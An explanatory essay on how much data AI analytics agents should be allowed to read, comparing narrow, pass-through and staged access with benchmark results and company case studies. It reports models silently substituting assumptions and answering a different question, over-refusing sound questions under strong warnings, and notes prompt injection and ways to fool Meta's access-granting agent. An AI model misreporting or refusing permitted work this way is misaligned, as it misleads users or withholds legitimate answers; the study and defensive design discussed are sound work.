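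The database will add up `users` or compare one day with the next without returning an error, so the agent gets no warning. According to *LatentRefusal* (2026), queries that run but don't match the question are a frequent risk when a system forces a model to answer.

*AbstentionBench* (2025), a general test of how language models handle unanswerable questions, counts a reply as abstaining if it expresses uncertainty or explains why the question can't be answered. A good reply to the manager's question about Canada would be "Between two and four, because the table counts users separately each day."

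### How often models notice

Models notice many unanswerable questions if their instructions mention the possibility, but far fewer if the instructions just ask for SQL.

Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025), in *Query Carefully*, wrote 80 questions that a cancer research database couldn't answer as asked and gave them to Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. With written rules about when to decline, the model recognised 37% of them as unanswerable. When also given examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, it recognised almost 80%. Taking the examples from the same 80 questions, excluding the one being tested, probably made the task easier.

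With examples, the model recognised nearly all the questions that needed a missing column, such as one about the 3D structure of a protein, but at most half of those that needed a missing value, such as one about "Martian cancer tissues". The model could see the names of the columns but not all the values in them. This is a problem for aggregate tables with minimum group sizes. If `daily_usage` leaves out Iceland because it has too few users, the `country` column is still there, and the agent may report that nobody in Iceland used the product.

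*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in conversations with simulated users. The instructions told the models they could write SQL, ask for clarification or explain why the database couldn't answer the question. On one of the two sets of questions, the models explained the problem correctly for 82.4% of unanswerable questions. The share rose to 89.7% when the researchers told the models the question type.

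The models were much worse at noticing ambiguity, and called about half of the ambiguous questions answerable. When they made this mistake, they asked for clarification in only 15% of conversations, compared with 80% when the researchers told them the question type. On the same set of questions, models that knew the type wrote the right query for 20.3% of ambiguous questions when they had to answer immediately, and 64.6% when they could ask for clarification first.

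The most recent test has the least encouraging results. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, gave 16 models 1,800 flawed questions and the 1,800 sound questions they had made them from. Some of the flawed questions needed missing data, while others were ambiguous or contradicted themselves. The researchers tried three versions of the instructions:

| the model's instructions | flawed questions noticed | sound questions that got SQL |
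|---|---|---|
| write SQL | 31.9% | 98.8% |
| the question may contain errors | 67.2% | 90.3% |
| the question contains a flaw | 93.1% | 52.3% |

With the plain instruction, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, noticed only 49.2% of the flaws. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, noticed 28.1%, so models are improving quickly. The strongest warning doesn't solve the problem, because models often acted on it when it was false. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, wrote SQL for only 0.4% of the sound questions. A company that tells its agent to be suspicious may therefore get fewer wrong answers but lose many correct ones.

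Of the flawed questions, those that need a table or column missing from the database's description most resemble what an agent confined to aggregates would face. With the milder warning, models noticed the flaw in 58.6% of these questions, compared with 92.3% of questions that contradicted the description outright. Lin and colleagues examined 8,000 failures and found that in 72.6% of them the model had filled a gap with an unsupported assumption, such as a substitute for the data the user asked about.

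Different instructions probably explain much of the gap between the 82.4% that Sullutrone and colleagues report and the 31.9% here. None of the three tests focuses on aggregate tables. Counting distinct users from daily counts may well be harder to recognise as a problem than anything in those tests, because the table has a `users` column and the question isn't ambiguous.

### Checks outside the model

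Software can catch some of these mistakes before the user sees a number. datasight's *How the agent works* describes a validator that inspects every query the model writes. It first checks that the tables exist, then applies rules that the project's owner has declared for particular columns, such as a rule against summing a column of rates. If the query breaks a rule, the validator blocks it and sends the model an error message so the model can try again.

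Having a validator enforce declared rules is much more reliable than relying on the model to calculate rates correctly, but it catches only the errors that the rules cover. The mistaken 5.5% error rate comes from averaging, so a rule that forbids only summing wouldn't catch it. For subscribers, a good rule has to allow summing over countries but forbid summing over days. If nobody declares a rule for a column, the validator can't check how a query aggregates it. datasight warns that a query can follow every rule, run without errors and "still answer the wrong question".

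*Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) proposes a stricter design, based partly on a system Wu led at Apple. A language model helps the user formulate a question, and ordinary software checks whether it matches one of a limited set that the system can answer. If it does, the system states the question in plain language, and the user confirms it before any calculation begins. If not, the system declines and suggests the nearest questions it can answer. The manager would at least see that the agent had changed the question. Wu accepts that the system will answer fewer questions, but gives no accuracy figures, so it's hard to judge how well the design works in practice.

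A refusal can also help the company cover more metrics. In the system that Pillai tested, a request for an undefined metric should go to the people responsible for definitions, who can add the metric if enough users need it and the company still has the detailed data to calculate it.

datasight can run an important question through more than one model and treat disagreement as a reason to investigate, but this check is weaker than it seems because models tend to make the same assumptions. Sullutrone and colleagues examined ambiguous questions that models had answered without asking for clarification. Where at least five models favoured one reading, 94% of them favoured the same one. If several models add up the two Canadian rows of `daily_usage`, they will all report four users.

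## The case for wider access, and ways to grant it in stages

An agent confined to aggregates can report that two of the writing assistant's requests failed last week, but not why. People who favour wider access argue that answering one "why" question is often more useful than answering ten routine ones. OpenAI, GitHub and Meta have all built agents that can read more than summary tables. A middle course is to start the agent with aggregates and give it a small amount of detail when a question needs it.

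### What an agent can do with the detail

People often don't know which questions will matter until something goes wrong. Luzzardi makes this argument in *LLMs Are Good at SQL. We Gave Ours Terabytes of CI Logs*, about an agent at Mendral that investigates failed software builds. A tool that returns a workflow's failure rate over a number of days can answer only that question, while an agent that writes its own SQL can ask questions its designers never thought of. An aggregate table is limited in the same way, because somebody chose its groupings before the question came up. Anthropic similarly complains that giving staff a restricted set of data often leaves their many less common business questions unanswered, so teams build more and more dashboards of their own.

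Explaining a change usually takes more detail than noticing it. In an example from Meta (2026), an analyst asks an agent why sign-ups dropped last Tuesday. The agent queries the sign-up table, finds the numbers look normal, checks whether the company changed its logging, and discovers that a software release altered the format of the events. An agent that could read only a daily total might well have blamed the marketing team, because the total would fall whether there were fewer sign-ups or fewer were recorded.

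But an agent can sometimes get the detail it needs without individual rows. When someone at OpenAI asked why connector use dipped in December, the company's agent traced the dip to a logging fault that began on 13 November 2025. Xu and colleagues give this as an example of what the agent learns from internal documents and Slack messages. In *AI Agents to Make Sense of Data at OpenAI*, a talk by Xu, the agent's technical lead, the agent investigates a jump in ChatGPT's weekly users. It splits the users by plan and region, considers whether duplicate logging inflated the count, and concludes that the launch of image generation caused the jump, checking the launch date against release notes and a news article. An aggregate table with columns for plan and region could have supported much of that work.

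The strongest argument for raw access is probably that it lets an agent check the aggregates themselves. Emma Tang, OpenAI's head of data infrastructure, told VentureBeat about two dashboards that disagreed about the growth in Plus subscribers. The agent found five reasons for the difference in a few minutes, which Tang thought would have taken a person hours or days. An agent that could read only the dashboards' totals could have confirmed little more than that they disagreed. Similarly, an agent with access to `requests` could discover that the nightly program had failed to exclude the company's test accounts.

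There is some evidence that agents do better when they can explore the data. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, gave two small models a standard set of database questions and found that success rose by between 14% and 70% as the models made more attempts. In a harder test, OpenAI's o3 had to combine data from two databases. It ran nearly 13 SQL queries per task on average and got about half of the tasks right. Much of this work is repetitive. Across 50 attempts at a question, often less than 10–20% of the steps in a model's queries were distinct. Hints about where to find the relevant information reduced the number of queries by 18%.

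These experiments support letting an agent explore, but it can also do that within a set of aggregate tables, and the experiments don't compare aggregates with raw logs. Even a capable model may not check its work unless told to. Tang called overconfidence "a really big problem", because the model would decide that it had found the right table and start the analysis. Results improved when the prompt made it spend longer comparing tables first. OpenAI also planned to have the agent check its results against the curated figures in existing dashboards. An agent can also use the log to check a dashboard, so one that can see both has more ways to catch a mistake than one that can see only one.

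### OpenAI's agent

OpenAI's agent has pass-through access, so each query runs with the personal credentials of the employee who asked. The 70,000 datasets that Xu and colleagues mention make up the whole platform, and any one employee can read only some of them. If the employee lacks permission for a table, the agent names the access group to join or uses a similar table the employee can read. Naming the group is useful because finding out whom to ask can take longer than getting the approval. Switching tables is riskier because the agent may end up answering a slightly different question.

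According to Tang, the agent works only in private channels or the user's own interface, and it can write only to a temporary test area that the company wipes periodically. Xu adds that in Slack, where more people may see an answer, a separate service detects and removes personal data. The answer links to the full results, and the linked page checks the reader's permissions before showing those results.

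OpenAI gave the agent wide access to data but narrowed almost everything else. The builders first gave the model all their tools, and it confused the ones that overlapped. Some pairs differed mainly in whether they used the service's credentials or the employee's. The team removed or merged tools until the choice was clearer. Tang reports that the agent also did better with less background information, provided that it was accurate and curated. OpenAI therefore gets much of the benefit of a narrow scope from routing, without blocking tables that employees could already read.

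Steering the agent toward curated data can also go wrong. In one of OpenAI's tests, the agent kept failing because it chose a curated table when the question needed a raw one. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the question for one about dashboards. With pass-through access, the team could fix this by changing the guidance. If the agent had been unable to read the raw table, it could at best have declined to answer.

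Pass-through access is only as safe as the user's existing permissions. Employees tend to accumulate access as they change teams, and much of it does little harm while nobody can find the tables. Tang calls finding the right table the agent's biggest problem, but an agent that solves it also makes forgotten permissions much easier to use. Meta described a similar change in August 2025. Its engineers used to find data by asking teammates or reading other people's code, and data owners granted access to closely related teams. These local decisions become harder when an AI system can process data from many parts of the company at once.

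### GitHub's Qubot

GitHub's *How we built an internal data analytics agent* describes Qubot, which any employee can ask about any data model in the company's warehouse. Qubot can reach raw events, cleaned data and curated business tables, the layers that Databricks calls bronze, silver and gold. GitHub intends it for exploratory questions, such as which group of users has the highest retention on a feature. Daily counts can't answer that, because retention depends on whether the same people come back.

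GitHub supplies different guidance for each layer. Product teams describe the raw events they record, the data team provides example queries and required filters for the cleaned tables, and business teams define the metrics in the curated tables. In GitHub's experiments, well-structured guidance made Qubot more accurate and three times faster. This suggests that a company with useful raw events should document them, since an agent with access to an undocumented log still has to guess what its columns mean.

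Hundreds of employees use Qubot, and GitHub says that far fewer questions now reach its data team's Slack channels. Wide access seems to have led people to use more data, which was the aim. It also creates more copies of the data. Qubot saves each result as a report in a pull request, the form GitHub's engineers use to propose changes to code. If a result contains individual rows, the report holds a second copy of them with its own permissions, and that copy remains after the rows are deleted from the warehouse.

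### Meta's Analytics Agent and the 88% figure

Meta's Analytics Agent began with the finding that 88% of queries by the company's data scientists use only tables that the same person queried in the previous 90 days. The warehouse has millions of tables, but one analyst's work typically involves a few dozen. Language models therefore use each employee's past queries to write descriptions of the tables and how that person uses them. When the employee asks a question, the agent starts from those descriptions. It can also start from a colleague's history, which helps someone new to a team.

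Six months after a dedicated engineering team formed around the project, 77% of Meta's data scientists and data engineers were using the agent every week, along with about five times as many people in other jobs. The 88% figure helps explain why this was feasible. Each person mostly uses a small set of tables, so an agent that works well with a few dozen tables can answer most of a data scientist's questions.

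The 88% figure measures how often people return to the same tables, not whether those tables hold raw logs or aggregates. An engineer who queries the same raw click log every morning contributes to it, so the figure doesn't show that aggregates would be enough.

The 88% figure is also a share of queries, and a question may take several. If an investigation needs ten queries, and each has an independent 88% chance of using only familiar tables, the chance that all ten do is 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%. If the unfamiliar queries cluster in a few investigations, as many as 88% of investigations could stay within familiar tables. So a company that limited each analyst's agent to tables the analyst had used in the last 90 days might interrupt between an eighth and nearly three-quarters of such investigations.

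Existing permissions also affect the figure, because people can query only tables they know about and are allowed to read. And the figure describes data scientists, who are a minority of the agent's users. A sales manager who has never written a query has no history for the agent to learn from.

Meta uses the history for routing, and the agent can look elsewhere when the familiar tables don't suffice. This seems an excellent way to route, but using the history to set permissions would be odd, because it would lock people out of the tables they had not thought to use before.

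### How often Mendral's agent reads raw logs

Mendral's agent, which always has access to raw logs, investigates failures in continuous integration, the automated building and testing of software after each code change. The agent can query a table with one row per job, or the raw logs with one row per line of output. Each query covers only the customer under investigation. In one case, the agent moved from the job records to the log lines and traced an unreliable test to an update of an external software component three weeks earlier.

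Luzzardi analysed 52,312 queries from 8,534 sessions:

| | job table | raw log lines |
|---|---|---|
| queries | about 33,000 | about 19,000 |
| sessions that used it | 8,210 | 5,413 |
| median query time | 20 milliseconds | 110 milliseconds |
| 95% of queries finished within | 80 milliseconds | 18.1 seconds |

The raw logs account for 37% of the queries but appear in 63% of the sessions. The agent usually starts with a cheap question about jobs, such as how often a workflow fails, and reads the log lines once it has something to look for. If Mendral had allowed only the job table, nearly two-thirds of these investigations would have had to stop early or take another route. The remaining 3,121 sessions never touched the raw logs. (Luzzardi gives an average of 4.4 queries per session, but the totals work out at 6.1.)

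Speed is usually not an obstacle to raw access. Most raw-log queries finish in a fraction of a second because Mendral sorts the data by customer and time and keeps an index that lets the database skip irrelevant text. But about 1,000 queries each scanned more than a billion rows, and half of those took over 31 seconds.

The figures come from a company that sells the agent, and they don't include how often its diagnoses were right. They also cover a task that is nearly all diagnosis. A finance team asking about last quarter's revenue would presumably need individual rows much less often.

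### How well agents answer questions about events

Raw events are useful only if the agent interprets them correctly. In *Generating Expressive and Customizable Evals for Timeseries Data Analysis Agents with AgentFuel*, Maddi, Naval and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on invented data from an online shop, a network of sensors and a telephone company. The agents included products from Databricks and Snowflake and two open-source tools, one of which the researchers ran with three models. Each agent answered every question three times.

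| what the question depends on | example | correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| events in any order | how many times people viewed a product | 73% |
| the order or timing of events | how many views happened while the user had something in the cart | 34% |
| an incident the agent has to find | how slow the affected network link was during the fault | 10% |

A common mistake on the shopping question was to count views without checking whether the cart was full at the time. The same kind of mistake is easy to make with the writing assistant's log. If the manager asks how many requests people sent after an error, a query might find everyone who had an error and count all their requests. It would return four, three from u17 and one from u63. The right answer is one, because u63's only request was the one that failed, and u17 sent one request before the error, the one that failed, and one afterward.

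On incidents, the agents tended to assume a time window instead of looking for one in the data. They also compared a machine with an overall average when its own past behaviour would have been a better guide. Trying again didn't help much, because the agents gave the same response across the three runs 76% of the time on average, so their mistakes were mostly consistent. That weakens the argument that a model can check its own work, at least by running the same analysis again.

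Current agents would probably do better. The Snowflake agent appeared to be using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, and the researchers gave all the agents only basic descriptions of the data. AgentFuel is also a proprietary tool from Rockfish Data, which has an interest in showing that other tests miss these failures. But the agents did much worse on the kinds of question that people cite in favour of raw access. They got about a third of the questions about the order of events right, and most of the rest were wrong answers that a user might have believed. An agent that declined all of those questions would have got none right, but it would also have given no wrong answers.

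Summaries can be hard to interpret too. *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) contains 750 multiple-choice questions about charts of measurements such as error counts and response times, taken from 63 real incidents at Datadog. GPT-5 scored highest among the existing models tested, at 62.7%. Models and human experts made different mistakes, and choosing the right answer whenever either the model or the expert had it would have scored 87.2%. This is a good reason to keep a person involved in an investigation.

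An agent may also do better if it reads the raw data last. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses 335 failures from three companies' systems, in which a model must work out details such as which component failed, when and why. Earlier agents that explored the raw records by writing their own code solved at most 15.2% of the cases. In EviRCA, ordinary software first scans the records for anything abnormal and writes a short card about each finding. The model reads the cards through eight fixed tools, one of which returns a sample of raw log lines from a component it already suspects. EviRCA solved 40.6% to 43.9% of the cases, depending on the model, and used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens.

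EviRCA changed several things at once, including how much the model was told about each system's layout, so its results can't be attributed entirely to the order of access. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, held the evidence constant and varied only the advice. Given the same precomputed list of anomalies, the model solved 14.1% of cases without rules for telling faults apart and 35.9% with rules they drew from failures on another part of the same system. They also observed that an agent with free access to the raw files often failed to check every file and settled on the first anomaly it found.

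### Staged access, step by step

Staged access applies this order to permissions. The agent can always read the aggregates and the log's column names, but it receives rows only for a particular purpose. For example, the writing assistant's manager might ask why requests failed in the week of 23 November.

The agent answers what it can from `daily_usage`, which shows one error on 23 November and one on 24 November, both in Canada. It then reports that the table doesn't contain the plan or the exact time of each failure, but that the metadata shows `requests` does. This step depends on the agent recognising that different logs could produce the same table, which models often fail to do.

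Next the agent requests a limited extract:

```yaml
question: Why did requests fail last week?
table: requests
columns: [time, country, plan]
filter: error = 1, from 23 to 29 November 2026
maximum_rows: 50
expires_after: 24 hours
```

An engineer can judge this request in a minute because it states exactly which data the agent would receive. If the engineer approves, software creates a temporary view of only those columns and rows and lets the agent read it. The result has two rows, one from a free account and one from a paid account, so the plan probably isn't the cause. The agent might then request the text of those two requests. This extract is more sensitive because it contains what people typed and could include hostile instructions, but it covers only two messages, not the whole log.

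Software outside the model has to enforce the approval. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends checking permissions before a query runs and ensuring that nothing the model writes can expand its access to data. It also points out that a user may have permission to see only some of the data a question covers. If the manager may see Canadian failures but not Icelandic ones, the software should release only the Canadian rows, and the agent should mention the restriction in its answer.

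The company records who asked, which query ran, how many rows it returned and who approved it, and deletes the view when the time is up. If *A* is the aggregate data and *E* is everything released during a session, the data *D* that a compromised session can disclose has a clear limit:

*D* ⊆ *A* ∪ *E*

In this case *E* is two rows. If they are sensitive, the company should delete the conversation as well as the view.

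Finally, the data team checks the log of extracts for recurring questions. If managers ask for errors by plan every few weeks, the team can add a weekly table of requests and errors by plan, with a minimum number of users in each group. Later questions about errors by plan then need no approval. The set of aggregates improves with use because the team learns from the log which ones people need, which is hard to guess in advance.

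### Meta's partial data preview

Meta's system for granting access shows how this might work with many thousands of employees. It uses one agent to help the employee who wants data and another to act for the team that owns it. When an employee runs into a restricted table, the user's agent first suggests alternatives, such as a less restricted table, an existing analysis, or a version of the query without the restricted columns. If none of these is enough, the agent can help the employee request full permission, and for now a person oversees that process.

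Between the two is the partial data preview, for employees who need only a small part of a table while they work out whether it is useful. Suppose an engineer wakes at midnight to fix a failed data pipeline and finds that a table is off limits. The preview works roughly as follows:

1. The user's agent collects the engineer's job profile and recent activity, including code changes, tasks, incident reports and documents. It infers that the engineer is trying to fix the pipeline.
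2. Software analyses the shape of the query, for example whether it calculates totals or takes a random sample.
3. The owner's agent looks up what the table and its columns contain, and reads the owning team's written rules for access.
4. A language model decides whether to allow the query and gives its reasons.
5. A separate set of fixed rules calculates the risk, and a guardrail checks that the model's decision is consistent with the result.
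6. The system stores the decision and the steps that led to it, and the table's owners can review them and give feedback.

Each employee also has a data budget that refreshes daily and is based on how much data they typically access. Meta calls this budget the first line of defence.

The checks protect against different things. Checking the query's shape can separate a request for an average from an attempt to copy the table, but a person can still subtract one permitted total from another to work out an individual's data. A random sample makes it hard to look up a particular person, but it still exposes the people in it. If the budget allowed 1,000 rows a day, someone who stole an employee's login could take no more than that before the next day, but a patient insider could take 30,000 in a month. The budget also wouldn't stop a thief who wanted only one row, such as a celebrity's record.

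Inferring the purpose of a request from recent activity is the cleverest part, and probably the easiest to fool. An employee who wants to see a table could create a task that seems to require it. Text in a post or document might also lead the model to infer the wrong purpose. Meta says the rule-based controls are there in case the agent is attacked or malfunctions. It seems right to have the model assess whether a request makes sense and to use fixed rules to limit the damage if its assessment is wrong.

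Meta tests the system every day against real past requests, but hasn't published how often it wrongly grants access or refuses a legitimate request. The design is convincing on paper, but without those figures it is hard to judge how well it works in practice.

### Comparing the three designs

| | narrow | pass-through | staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| coverage | questions that someone anticipated | anything the user's own permissions can answer | anticipated questions, and others after approval |
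| most that one session can disclose | the aggregates | everything the user may read | the aggregates and the released extracts |
| upkeep | new tables as questions change | correct permissions for every employee | tables, plus a system for approvals and records |
| waiting time | none, or days for a new table | none | none, or minutes to days for an extract |

Coverage in the table refers to the questions that could be answered from the data. AgentFuel's results show that an agent with the right data can still get the answer wrong.

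Narrow access makes most sense for a large audience that asks recurring questions and can't tell when an answer is wrong. Anthropic's Slack agent is close to this design, since everyone in a channel shares its access. Anthropic advises companies to consider how technical their users are, because data scientists can recognise errors that other employees would pass along. The people who most need protection from a misread log also usually ask questions that a good aggregate can answer, such as how many customers the company had last month.

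The case for pass-through access is much stronger for analysts and engineers. They can already query the raw tables by hand, so withholding those tables from the agent protects the data only from the agent's failures. They can also read the SQL, which Meta's Analytics Agent shows with every number. The main remaining danger is prompt injection, which a company can reduce by keeping the conversation private, using read-only credentials and giving the agent few other tools. The company may also reasonably exclude a handful of its most sensitive tables, even when the analyst can open them.

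Staged access works well when the data is sensitive enough to justify a delay and people need detail only occasionally, as when a product manager investigates one strange week. It works badly for constant investigation. If a person had spent five minutes approving each of the 5,413 Mendral sessions that read raw logs, the approvals would have taken about 450 hours, and the approver would surely have stopped reading the requests long before the end. An agent that investigates constantly needs standing access to the logs, limited to one customer at a time, as Mendral's agent has.

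Many companies will want more than one of these designs. The company behind the writing assistant could give its managers an agent that reads `daily_usage` and can request extracts, and give the engineers who fix failures a separate one that reads `requests` directly. Two agents take more work to maintain than one, and they will sometimes give different answers to the same question. A second agent would hardly be worth the extra work for a company with a staff of five who can all open the log already.
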